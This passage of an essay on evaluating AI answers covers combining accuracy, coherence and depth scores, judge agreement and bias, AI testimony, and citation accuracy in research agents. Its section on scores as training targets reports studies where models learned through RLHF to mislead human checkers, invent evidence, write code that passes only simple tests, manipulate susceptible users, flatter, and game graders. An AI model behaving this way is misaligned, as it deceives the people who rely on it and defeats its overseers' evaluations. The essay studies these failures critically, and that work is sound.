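Their examples support the narrower claim that a true text can be useless for answering a question, and that an error can be harmless if the answer doesn't depend on it. Asked who wrote the song "The Glory of Love", LLaMA produced a text that named Billy Hill correctly but got a lesser detail wrong, and the reader still answered "Billy Hill". FLAN-T5's text credited Irving Berlin, and the reader repeated the mistake. For a question about precipitation with a high concentration of acids, the retriever found an accurate passage about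 ice pellets, and the reader answered "icy rain". B's error is not harmless, because the answer depends on the false claim.

### Later evidence on relevance and coherence

No direct replication of CONNER seems to have appeared. The nearest test is *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024), which gave models two passages of similar length for each question, one retrieved and one model-written, only one of which led to the correct answer. GPT-4 answered 91% of the Natural Questions items correctly when that was the model-written passage, but only 18% when it was the retrieved one. It favored model-written passages partly because they resembled the question more closely, even when they were wrong, and partly because retrieved passages are cut from longer articles and are often incomplete.

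This changes how we should read CONNER's finding. Relevance makes a reader more likely to use a text, which is good only if the text is true. Relevance can't simply make up for a factual error, because it may also spread the error.

Relevant text doesn't always help, even when it is sound. In *Why does in-context learning fail sometimes?* (2024), models gave worse answers on average with highly relevant background than with irrelevant background or none. Whether the text contains the needed fact seems to matter more. *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) covers 7,739 cases in which a system had retrieved every paragraph it needed and then had to shorten the text to fit a limit. The shortening removed the answer in 27% of these cases. The reader's average score was 0.20 when the answer was removed and 0.61 when it was kept.

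Some evidence also supports being relaxed about small mistakes. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) planted an error in the first sentence of biographies, such as the wrong birth date for Harrison Ford, and had a model continue them. The factual precision of the next sentence fell by only 0.5%. But a wrong birth date has few consequences for the rest of a life, whereas B's invasion shapes nearly everything after it. Textual coherence can also matter for some tasks. *eTracer* (2026) found that a model became 21.1% worse at detecting contradictions when the sentences it read were in random order.

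A proper test would vary truth and relevance separately, and the documents in *Context or Knowledge* (2026) would suit it. For a question about the capital of France, they include a true statement about Paris, a false one that names another city, a true statement about Cairo and an irrelevant sentence about a library. The study used them to test whether models can identify where their answers came from, but the same design could show how much a false but relevant text harms the answer.

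### Sums and floors applied to the three answers

The first four rows below show invented grader scores for the three answers about 1914. The last three rows combine those scores in different ways.

| | A (dates) | B (invasion) | C (two readings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Coherence | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Efficacy | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.4 |
| Depth | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.575 | 0.775 | 0.7625 |
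| Harmonic mean | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy floor of 0.9, then average of the rest | 0.43 | rejected | 0.70 |

With equal weights, B wins. Some testers do average this way. *RARE* (2025), for example, checks question-and-answer pairs by averaging a clarity score and a correctness score, each out of five. A perfectly clear answer that contradicts the reference therefore gets 3, the same as an answer that scores 3 on both.

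A tester could give accuracy more weight. If the other three criteria share the remainder equally, C overtakes B once accuracy has just over 27% of the total, so B's win depends on a difference of about two percentage points in one weight. A heavier weight increases the penalty for a falsehood, but high scores on the other criteria can still offset it. With accuracy at 40%, C scores 0.80, and so would a version of B that had full marks for everything except accuracy.

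The harmonic mean is sometimes suggested as a compromise. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an index that uses it to stop one high score from inflating the total. Here it increases B's lead over C, because it penalises the lowest score whatever that score measures, and C's lowest (0.4 for efficacy) is below B's (0.5 for accuracy). It therefore penalises C's hard prose more than B's invented invasion, although the invention is the more serious fault.

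An accuracy floor excludes any answer that scores below a set minimum, however well written, and the other criteria rank the rest. With a floor of 0.9, C wins comfortably. If the tester raises the floor to 0.96, only A is left, so the winner is a list of dates that doesn't answer the question.

This assumes that the graders ignored truth when they scored B for coherence, efficacy and depth. On the fuller definitions, B can't score 0.95 for efficacy, because its readers' confidence is not well founded. It can't score 0.7 for depth either, because it gives wrong answers about what would have happened otherwise. If we cut those two scores to 0.3 and 0.2, B's average falls to 0.49 and it comes last. An average can therefore reject B without a floor, but only by counting the same falsehood three times. It is clearer to keep the scores separate, as Razdan and Balamurugan do by forbidding their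 coherence judge to score accuracy, and then to state truth's special role explicitly. The scores are easily mixed, as in the competition prompt used in *RAGtifier* (2025), where the "correctness" mark combines coverage of the reference answer with relevance "regardless its factual correctness".

### Setting a floor that works

An accuracy floor is only as reliable as the score it is applied to. B's score of 0.5 reflects how much of the answer depends on its false claims. A checker that only counted correct claims might find eight claims in B, reject the two about Russia's attack and give it 0.75. If the model then added twelve correct dates from A, 18 of 20 claims would be correct, and B would score 0.90 and pass.

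CONNER scores a text's factuality by its weakest sentence, so padding can't raise the score. This rule is too strict for most purposes, though, because one wrong date would give a long and otherwise excellent history a low score. A better rule for explanations would be to reject an answer if any claim its conclusion depends on is false, and to count other mistakes in the ordinary way. Someone has to decide which claims the conclusion depends on, but this is easy for B because we can remove the invasion and see whether the explanation still works.

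A floor of 0.90 also fails an answer that scores 0.89, although Amatya and colleagues found that changing the source of evidence can move an accuracy score by far more than 0.01. One remedy is to use two cut-offs. *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that does this for the relevance of retrieved documents. The system uses the documents if at least one scores above the upper cut-off, searches the web instead if all score below the lower one, and otherwise combines both sources. A grader could likewise accept answers above the upper cut-off, reject those below the lower one and send the rest to a person to check.

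Even a well-designed minimum standard for truth lets through what Li and colleagues call "distortions that escape conventional accuracy checks". An answer that gave only the case against Berlin would pass if every claim were correct, so a grader would have to mark it down for depth.

### Which rule suits which question

For a question with one checkable answer that someone will act on, the minimum truth score should be close to 1. A clear reply that names the wrong dish doesn't help a guest with a chicken allergy. The other criteria then matter only for choosing between correct replies.

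A weighted sum makes more sense when mistakes do little harm and somebody will check the answer before relying on it. A historian looking for ideas to follow up in the archives might give depth half the weight, because a false lead wastes only an afternoon, while a good one might result in a book. The historian should still know that the highest-scoring idea may be false.

For "Why did the First World War begin?", a grader can apply a floor to the claims that evidence can settle, such as who mobilised and when, but has to assess C's judgment between its two readings by depth and coherence. The verdict also depends on the intended reader. If a schoolteacher also required at least 0.5 for efficacy, C would fail and A would win by default, though the sensible verdict would be that none of the three is good enough and C needs rewriting.

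If the purpose is to compare models rather than choose an answer, it may be better to keep the scores separate. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, scores factuality as a separate task from editorial judgment, with standards set mainly by specialists who have fact-checking experience. *ELEVATE-GenAI* (2025), a set of guidelines for health economics, also asks researchers to report factuality separately, and points out that a summary can follow a study's structure accurately while getting its findings wrong. Separate scores let readers apply their own weights, which may heavily favour accuracy. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), which combined interviews, a survey and a large experiment, concluded that people ultimately judge AI systems on accuracy.

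### Four indicators from fact-checking

In *What is a fact in the age of generative AI?*, Laurence Dierickx, Andreas Lothe Opdahl and colleagues (2026) propose a different set of indicators: accuracy, verifiability, contextual relevance and consistency. They start from the view that fact-checkers work with three kinds of fact, based on evidence, interpretation or rules, and that a model's output doesn't fit any of them well. They call such output "emergent facts", meaning plausible claims that vary with the prompt and have no traceable origin.

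Dierickx and colleagues hold that emergent facts need external validation, and they do not use the term to excuse falsehoods. They contrast emergent facts with "algorithmic truth", which rests on internal coherence or plausibility. The name is still unfortunate. Skeptophilia's *Emergent nonsense* (2026), a blog post on the paper's abstract, objects that output that might be true or false cannot count as a fact of any kind, which is hard to dispute.

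None of the four scores in the 1914 example measures verifiability separately. CONNER covers part of it under factuality, by recording how often the evidence neither supports nor contradicts a text. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses a prompt that could measure another part, by asking a model whether a claim is specific and objective enough to check. B's opening sentence, "The war began because Russia attacked first", would fail if read on its own, because it doesn't specify which war. "The First World War began because Russia attacked first" would pass but still be false, so verifiability is useful only if somebody checks the claim.

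The paper is purely theoretical, so it has no results to compare with CONNER's. Applied to the three answers, the indicators would show that B is inaccurate, as long as nobody averaged them. A's faults would be harder to detect, because its dates are accurate, easy to verify, relevant to the question and consistent with one another. C would probably score lower than A, because its judgment about which reading explains more is harder to verify. That ranking may suit a fact-checker deciding what a newspaper can safely print, but not a student who wants to know why the war began.

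## How reliable human and model judges are on these criteria

The rules for combining scores are useful only if the scores themselves are reliable. The scores for A, B and C were made up, but real ones come from people or model judges. Before relying on a score for coherence, efficacy or depth, a tester should check that different judges agree on it more often than they would by chance, and that it measures something the judge's other scores don't.

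### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two graders sort the same 100 answers into clear and unclear.

| | Second grader: clear | Second grader: unclear |
|---|---|---|
| First grader: clear | 82 | 8 |
| First grader: unclear | 8 | 2 |

They agree on 84 answers, which sounds impressive. But each of them calls 90% of the answers clear, so they would agree often even if neither had read a word. Two people who said "clear" at random nine times in ten would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of the answers. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

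κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Here it is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. The graders barely agree on which answers are unclear, since at least one of them objected to 18 answers but both objected to only two. If each had called half the answers clear, the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68.

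A judge that approves nearly everything can look better than it is. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from weak ones. With a standard prompt, LLaMA-3.3-70B, an older open model, approved every proposal that experts considered sound but caught only 5.4% of the weak ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it caught 55.6% of the weak proposals and still approved 74.4% of the sound ones. The published scores imply that about three quarters of the proposals were weak, so kappa is roughly 0.03 with the standard prompt and 0.23 with the aggressive one.

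A high kappa doesn't show that the judges are right, because two graders who knew nothing about 1914 could agree perfectly on a large set of answers like B.

### One impression under several names

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that army officers rating their men gave each man suspiciously similar marks for physique, intelligence and leadership. Psychologists call this the halo effect. A grader who likes an answer may give it high marks for coherence, efficacy and depth without considering them separately. Two graders with the same general impression would then agree closely, so kappa wouldn't reveal the problem.

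A strong correlation between coherence and depth scores doesn't prove a halo effect, because people who understand a subject often write about it coherently too. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske suggested a better check in 1959. Suppose two graders' depth scores have a correlation of 0.5, while each grader's own depth and coherence scores have a correlation of 0.8. We could then predict a grader's depth score better from the same grader's coherence score than from the other grader's depth score, which is a bad sign for a score meant to measure depth.

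The most direct check is to change one quality of an answer and leave the others alone. The corrected version of B, with Russia's mobilisation in place of the invasion, should score higher than B for accuracy and about the same for textual coherence. The simplified C should score higher than C for efficacy but not for depth. If all the scores rise each time, the judge is not scoring the qualities separately.

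Experts can judge some criteria separately. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), models wrote research proposals using only literature available in 2025. Experts compared these proposals with papers researchers published in 2026, without knowing which were which. The models' proposals came closest to the papers on presentation and were furthest behind on expected success. If the experts had been scoring a single overall impression, the two gaps should have been about the same.

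### Evaluators who confused the criteria

Judges did much worse in *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, December 2025). Three evaluators graded answers from four chatbots over three rounds, without knowing which chatbot had written each answer. Two analysts also graded the answers, then looked for patterns in the evaluators' scores and comments. The evaluators and analysts all belonged to the research team, at the University of Aveiro in Portugal.

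The first round had ten questions about real events, such as the 2024 Olympics, and the evaluators scored each answer from 1 to 5 on a long list of named criteria. The second round had seven everyday problems, such as a bus passenger's rights after a delay, and the form replaced the names of the criteria with plain questions. The third round had six questions, most of them trick questions about things that don't exist, and the evaluators only had to say whether they saw an error and describe it.

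The evaluators mixed up criteria in both scored rounds, confusing correctness with depth, consistency, bias and how up to date an answer was. One complained that a chatbot had named only one of several public health problems at the Olympics, although the question asked for one. When the three evaluators rated the relevance of the same travel plan, one gave it the lowest score, one a middling score and one the highest.

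The evaluators also tended to reward answers for their length and number of references, and missed errors that a careful reader could have found. When a user who could travel only in mid-May wanted to see cherry blossom in Japan, Le Chat listed blossom festivals and mentioned only at the end that the trees have usually finished flowering by then. The evaluators rarely reported irrelevant material like this. Gemini correctly wrote that a "UNESCO Charter on AI Education" did not exist, then listed changes in it, and no evaluator objected. Oliveira and colleagues call such failures hermeneutic because fluent, well-organised text hides a distortion of meaning.

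They conclude that people and models produce these errors together, but it seems more accurate to say that the answer contains the error and the reader misses it. The nonexistent charter would still be an error in the answer if all three evaluators had caught it.

This is a small study, and its evidence is mainly the analysts' interpretation of the comments. The main text gives no kappa or similar statistic. Everyone found the work exhausting, which may have caused some of the confusion, and a mishap with the citations spoiled the citation part of the first round. Nobody graded a clumsily written version of the same answers, so we can't tell how many errors the evaluators missed because the writing was fluent. But the evaluators were academics who study communication and knew the purpose of the experiment, so ordinary readers would probably not be much better at catching such errors.

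### What model judges prefer

A model judge doesn't get tired, but it has biases. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, list formatting, jargon or vagueness, and tested preference models on them. Developers train these models to predict which of two answers people will like better. The models chose the exaggerated version more than 60% of the time, and their choices differed from people's in about 40% of cases. Because each pair differed mainly in one feature, this is better evidence of bias than the correlation between length and score that Sharma and colleagues found for research reports.

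Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, added phrases expressing certainty or doubt to answers without changing whether the answers were correct. The judges they tested, including GPT-4o, tended to mark down answers with either kind of phrase, but penalised doubt more. Developers who used such a judge to choose between the two styles in the invented example about readers' trust would probably pick the confident one, which left readers worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

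How often model judges agree with experts depends on the question. In OpenAI's GDPval (2025), professionals from 44 occupations compared pieces of work such as reports and presentations. An automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time, and they agreed with each other 71%. In HealthBench, another OpenAI test from 2025, doctors wrote criteria for each medical conversation, and GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors on whether a response met a criterion about as well as doctors agreed with one another. These are good results, but in HealthBench the doctors had already decided what a good response should contain. The depth rubrics for research reports divide the work in the same way.

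### Choosing between research proposals

Some judgments are hard to break into criteria and have no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests one of these, the ability to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence. Four of them rated the proposals for each question, then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. A pair of proposals could enter the test if one researcher scored them at least two points apart after the discussion and was strongly confident about both. Baig and colleagues also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs of proposals.

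The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time. To estimate how well people would do, Baig and colleagues compared the same preferences with scores from researchers who had rated the proposals but had not taken part in that discussion, and found 77% agreement. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is twice the rate of agreement minus 1, which is 0.54 for people and 0.20 for Fable 5.

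Even 0.20 may overstate the model's ability. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all of them had guessed at random on every pair, there would be roughly a 40% chance of at least one scoring 60%. The pairs also share proposals, so they provide less independent evidence than 92 separate pairs would. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when allowed to reason for longer, and by the same amount in a harder version in which it scored one proposal at a time. I think it probably has some ability at this task, but not much.

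Changing the order of the proposals could shift a model's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although the rubric for both models and researchers included an instruction not to focus on that. This second fault was worst in the 18 pairs where both proposals were written for the same question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on those pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the other 74 pairs, so to average 60% overall it must have been right on only about four of the 18. It was asked about the quality of the research but seems to have judged its relevance to the question, which looks like the same mistake that the evaluators in Aveiro made.

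The other 18 models all scored within two standard deviations of 50%, which is close enough to be chance. The lowest score was about 41%. If all 18 models had been guessing, one of them would quite likely have scored that low, so the score doesn't show that the model's taste was the opposite of the researchers'.

### What the expert labels are worth

Before the discussions, the researchers agreed on only 53% of comparisons, hardly better than chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement was clearly above chance, at 68%, only for judgments that researchers still felt strongly about after a discussion, and these made up fewer than one in five comparisons. The 68% can't be due to people giving in to their partners, because it measures agreement with researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. Perhaps the discussions mainly helped people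 recognise which of their opinions others would share.

The 77% therefore covers only pairs in which one researcher saw a clear winner, so it doesn't mean that researchers usually agree about proposals. After questions from readers on the forum LessWrong, one of the people behind *TASTE* accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than "pairs of researchers, after a discussion stage". Another reader pointed out that the researchers had only about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion.

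Baig and colleagues also classified the reasons for disagreement, using transcripts of the discussions. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, which more time would probably fix. In 23% the researchers had different expectations about facts that an experiment could settle, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. In another 21% they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. There may be no correct answer in those cases, so a model that disagreed with the label would not necessarily be wrong.

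Agreement among experts also doesn't show that the proposal they prefer would lead to better research. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out an idea from either an expert or a language model. Other experts then reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from. The models' ideas had scored higher as proposals, but after execution their scores fell much further than those of the experts' ideas, and the advantage disappeared. Expert opinion of a proposal is thus itself a proxy for the quality of the resulting research, and in this study it was biased towards the models' ideas.

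Some tests avoid expert labels. *TastyBench*, for example, asks models to predict how quickly a paper will collect citations, but its creators suspect that this is a poor proxy too. Low scores on *TASTE* therefore don't prove that these models have poor research judgment in general, but they do show that the models can't yet replace the ten researchers.

### Scores as training targets

So far the judges have been grading answers from models that weren't trained to score well with them. Developers also use judges' scores to train models, which can make those scores much less informative. Suppose a judge gives one point for a correct answer and half a point for a confident tone. Before training, confident answers might also be correct more often, so the total would be a fair guide to accuracy. But during training, a model that can't get any more answers right can still earn the extra half point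 by sounding confident, which raises its scores without improving its accuracy.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed that RLHF can make people more likely to accept a model's wrong answers. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the kind of training that made InstructGPT's answers more popular with raters. Wen and colleagues used it on small models that answered questions about long passages or wrote computer programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to check each answer. People approved more of the models' answers after RLHF, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, but they had learned to make up or select evidence for wrong answers and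 to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people were likely to run.

Those models are obsolete, and people with more time would have caught more of the errors, but later work has found similar effects in other settings. In a study first released in late 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating the rest normally. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained models to win over simulated audiences. In an election task, their models gained 4.9% in vote share while producing 22.3% more disinformation. The simulated people in both studies were language models, so the effects may differ in size with real people.

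In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that had been limiting the flattery.

Current models sometimes reason in writing about how they will be graded or rewarded, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls "verbalized metagaming". A model can do this without deceiving the grader, and may still learn the task. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, has a less charitable impression of the next version, finding it very good at "going after what an AI grader will regard highly", which may not be what the user wanted. That is one commentator's opinion, but we would expect this behavior if developers had relied heavily on model judges in training.

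The same thing could happen to any score for coherence, efficacy or depth. As a training target, the coherence prompt that gave full marks to nine in ten answers would barely reward improvement and would not reward accuracy. A depth rubric that rewards covering many connected topics would encourage padding. In *TASTE*, models shown examples of the researchers' preferences often just worked out which techniques particular researchers liked. A model in training might similarly learn to please its judges instead of improving its judgment. Baig and colleagues recommend keeping *TASTE* out of training and using it to check whether a training method has worked. This is safer, but developers who try many methods and keep the one with the highest score are still selecting for whatever the test rewards.

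Anthropic gives a related reason for starting its work on automated safety research with problems that have public tests, such as deception. It cites Bowkis and colleagues (2026), who argue that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because people judge the work imperfectly and miss errors. There is no comparable public test for the depth of a historical explanation. A developer training a model on depth scores could at least keep a different measure out of training, such as historians' grades for the model's answers to what-if questions, and stop if the depth scores kept rising but those grades did not.

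## What trust in an answer requires

Mary, who is allergic to chicken, is eating at a restaurant with a chatbot that answers questions about the menu. She can rely on the chatbot without trusting it. Relying on something means acting on the expectation that it will work, as people do with a thermometer. The philosopher Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trust involves more, because people who trust can be betrayed and not just disappointed. A broken thermometer disappoints its owner, but a host who knew about Mary's allergy and passed chicken off as fish would betray her. Karen Jones concluded in 1996 that nobody can trust a machine in this sense. In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) describes both views as mainstream.

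To rely on the chatbot sensibly, Mary needs a record of how accurately it has answered questions like hers. Suppose it has answered 950 questions about main ingredients, all correctly, and 50 about sauces, half of them correctly. Its overall accuracy is 97.5%, but it is too unreliable on sauces for her to trust its answers about them.

Calibration helps Mary if the chatbot states lower confidence when the question is about a sauce. A chatbot that claimed 97.5% confidence in every answer could be well calibrated overall, but that wouldn't help her judge an answer about a sauce. A link to the recipe would be better, because she could check the answer herself and would hardly need the chatbot's record.

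Trust also requires someone who is answerable for errors. The restaurant, unlike the chatbot, can apologise, correct the chatbot and pay compensation. Being answerable gives the restaurant a reason to keep the chatbot's record accurate, though it doesn't make any particular answer true. With people, trust can also partly replace a track record. Mary might eat at a friend's house without asking how often the friend has been right about ingredients, because she knows the friend cares whether she gets ill.

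### Whether a model can testify

Much of what people know comes from what others tell them, which philosophers call testimony. They disagree about why it justifies belief, and *The value of testimonial-based beliefs in the face of AI-generated quasi-testimony* (2024) distinguishes several positions. Reductionists hold that hearers need other evidence that the speaker is reliable. Non-reductionists hold that testimony can justify belief in its own right, usually on condition that the hearer has no reason for doubt. The assurance view holds that speakers offer a kind of guarantee by taking responsibility for what they say. If a chatbot can testify, a user might be entitled to believe it without checking its record.

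Most philosophers of testimony say that a machine can't testify. Freiman traces this view to three requirements. A testifier must intend to convey something, be open to criticism as a rational and responsible agent, and be someone whom others can trust. Jennifer Lackey also reserves testimony for persons, although her definition seems at first to include machines, since it counts any act of communication that hearers reasonably take as conveying information. Elizabeth Fricker calls recorded train announcements "fake testimony", but accepts that a passenger who finds out that an announcement is recorded still has her reason for believing it. Sanford Goldberg points out that when a computer gives us false information, we blame the programmer or our own use of the computer.

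Freiman thinks these accounts are too centred on human beings and proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony". To count, the output must express a proposition, the machine must generate and deliver it with no other person directly involved, and hearers must experience it as similar to human testimony. Mary's chatbot qualifies, but so would a chatbot with a terrible record, and it would meet the last condition more easily the more human it sounded. So the category describes how people acquire beliefs from machines, but it doesn't give people a reason to hold those beliefs.

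Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that an entity can make assertions only if it produces outputs whose function is to describe and the agents it deals with can sanction it. A model that developers have fine-tuned for correctness may meet the first requirement but fails the second, which bears on answerability. They also discuss people who use a model to make assertions by proxy. A restaurant that tells guests to consult its chatbot is arguably doing this, and guests can sanction the restaurant.

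Others look for a middle position. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, suggests that philosophers model AI's place among our sources of knowledge by treating it, where appropriate, as if it were a human testifier. Löschke (2025), in *Credible LLMs*, would assess models for credibility instead of trustworthiness. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects the question of whether a model deserves trust, because a model is not an agent and has nowhere inside it where claims can be "tested, withdrawn, or defended". That is too strong as a description of how models behave, since they often withdraw a claim when a user objects. Mary needs to know whether they withdraw false claims more often than true ones.

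She can find that out without deciding whether the chatbot's answers count as testimony. The reductionist's evidence is a record of reliability, which a thermometer can have as well as a witness. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) argues that people who can't assess the grounds for a claim have a duty to assess the reliability of its source. Hila also fears that reliable models will discourage people from trying to understand the grounds. Part of the argument is out of date, because it treats models as passing on information that people have already justified, but models now prove new theorems. The fear doesn't depend on that part, and new proofs that nobody understands may strengthen it.

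### How much a feature of an answer can show

A feature of an answer supports believing it only if the feature is commoner among true answers than among false ones. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the effect:

odds of truth, given the feature = odds beforehand × P(feature | true) / P(feature | false).

Suppose 80% of a model's past answers to a certain kind of question are true, so the odds are 4 to 1, and that 98% of its true answers and 95% of its false ones are polished. The fraction, 98/95, is about 1.03, so seeing that an answer is polished raises the probability that it is true only from 0.8 to about 0.805. If 90% of the true answers and 40% of the false ones pass some other check, the fraction is 2.25, and an answer that passes has odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.9.

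| Feature | True answers that have it | False answers that have it | Probability of truth if present | Probability of truth if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 98% | 95% | 0.805 | 0.62 |
| Passing the check | 90% | 40% | 0.90 | 0.40 |

Clumsy writing is a more useful sign than polish, since the probability that an answer is true falls to 0.62 when it is clumsily written. But fewer than three answers in a hundred are clumsy, so readers seldom get this warning. One answer in five fails the check, and those answers are more likely to be false than true.

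A model's track record matters as much as the check. If only half of a model's answers were true, passing the same check would raise the probability that an answer is true to 0.69, which is still below the 0.8 for the better model's answers before anyone checks them.

Readers also can't count features that have the same cause as separate evidence. If a fluent style makes an answer seem coherent, clear and deep, they have only one weak piece of evidence. Developers who train a model to display a feature will also tend to make it more common among false answers, so if a tester measured the fraction of false answers with that feature before training, the figure may be wrong afterwards.

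### Where coherence, efficacy and depth fall

Textual coherence is close to polish. The judge that Razdan and Balamurugan used gave full marks to 872 of 960 answers. If a judge gave full marks at that rate to a model whose answers are true 80% of the time, full marks could raise the probability that an answer is true to at most 0.88, and only if every true answer received them. The real effect is probably much smaller, because fluent but false answers like answer B would also get full marks.

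Some coherence checks do help to separate accurate answers from inaccurate ones. In Potash's experiment, widely inconsistent probabilities signalled larger errors, and each model gave its figures in separate conversations, so it couldn't adjust one to fit another. Coherence within a single answer is a much easier test to pass, because the model writes each sentence to follow from the last. Repeating a question is a test of intermediate difficulty. In the invented example of a model that had learned 30% of its answers wrong, a matching second answer multiplied the odds of truth by only about 1.17, whereas each independent witness against John multiplied the odds by three.

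The result for communicative efficacy depends on what the tester measures. In the invented comparison of two styles, readers of confident answers accepted 90% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones, a fraction of about 1.13. Readers of answers that expressed doubts accepted 80% and 40%, a fraction of 2. Real readers seem closer to the first group, since those in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Feeling well informed is about as weak a sign of truth as polish, because in the persuasion experiments it accompanied inaccurate claims as strongly as accurate ones.

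Nobody seems to have measured the fraction for interpretive depth. If a grader credits depth only for correct answers to what-if questions, depth will be an excellent sign of truth, but the grader must already know what is true. Other readers have to judge depth by length, vocabulary and the number of views the answer mentions. The evaluators in Aveiro tended to reward length and references while missing errors, so apparent depth is probably weak evidence of truth for readers who can't check the facts.

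This way of judging answers may seem unsuited to answer C, which compares two readings of July 1914. Perhaps no fact will ever settle which reading is better, so readers have to trust a procedure instead. They want to know that somebody examined the documents, considered the rival reading fairly and would change the conclusion if new evidence required it. This is reasonable, and Jing's and Razeghi's proposals are attempts to provide that assurance.

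But readers need evidence that a procedure works before they trust it, much as they do with a check. A historian could test one by putting in readings that the documents rule out, such as the claim that Serbia accepted every Austrian demand, along with readings that serious historians defend. If nine in ten of the defensible readings survived and only four in ten of the ruled-out ones did, survival would be a good reason to take a reading seriously. If both kinds survived equally often, readers could learn no more from the procedure's records and signatures than from polish.

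### What citations add

Developers often offer citations as the remedy, since readers can follow them to the grounds for a claim. In an early test, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) put 1,450 questions to four search engines that wrote their own answers, and had 34 annotators judge the results. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The answers that people found more useful tended to have less accurate citations, with a correlation of −0.96. A correlation that strong presumably compares the four engines' averages, so it rests on very few data points. Liu and colleagues suspect that some engines copied closely from web pages, which made their citations accurate but their answers less relevant.

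Those engines are obsolete, and research agents now read far more before they write. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, August 2025) tested nine systems on 303 questions. It used two grids for each answer, with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid recorded which sources each statement cited, and the other recorded which sources supported it, according to a model judge. Citation accuracy is the share of statement-source pairs marked in the first grid that are also marked in the second.

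The systems differed widely. For GPT-5's research agent, 12.5% of the relevant statements had no support in any listed source, and 79% of the citations were accurate. For Perplexity's agent, 97.5% of the relevant statements had no support, yet 58% of the citations were accurate. Both of Perplexity's figures can be right only if nearly all of its accurate citations were attached to statements that the audit classed as irrelevant. The judge's verdicts on support had a correlation of only 0.62 with human verdicts, so small differences between systems may mean little.

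Listing more sources did not guarantee better support. YouChat's agent listed an average of 57 sources per answer but cited only about a third of them. The research agents gave one-sided answers to debate questions 55% to 95% of the time, and checking that citations are accurate would not reveal this fault.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, separated three things that a reader might take as reassurance: the link works, the page is on the right topic, and the page supports the claim. They tested 14 models on 130 research questions. These are the results for four of the models, all of which newer ones have since replaced:

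| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |

Every link GPT-5.4 gave worked, so a working link did not help a reader judge whether the page supported the claim. Seeing that the page was on the right topic could raise the probability of support from 0.48 to at most 0.51. Reading the page closely enough to find the claim takes longer, and few people will do it for every citation in a long report.

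When Onweller and colleagues let models search more by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were relevant. Onweller and colleagues think the models mixed up facts from different sources when they had too many to combine.

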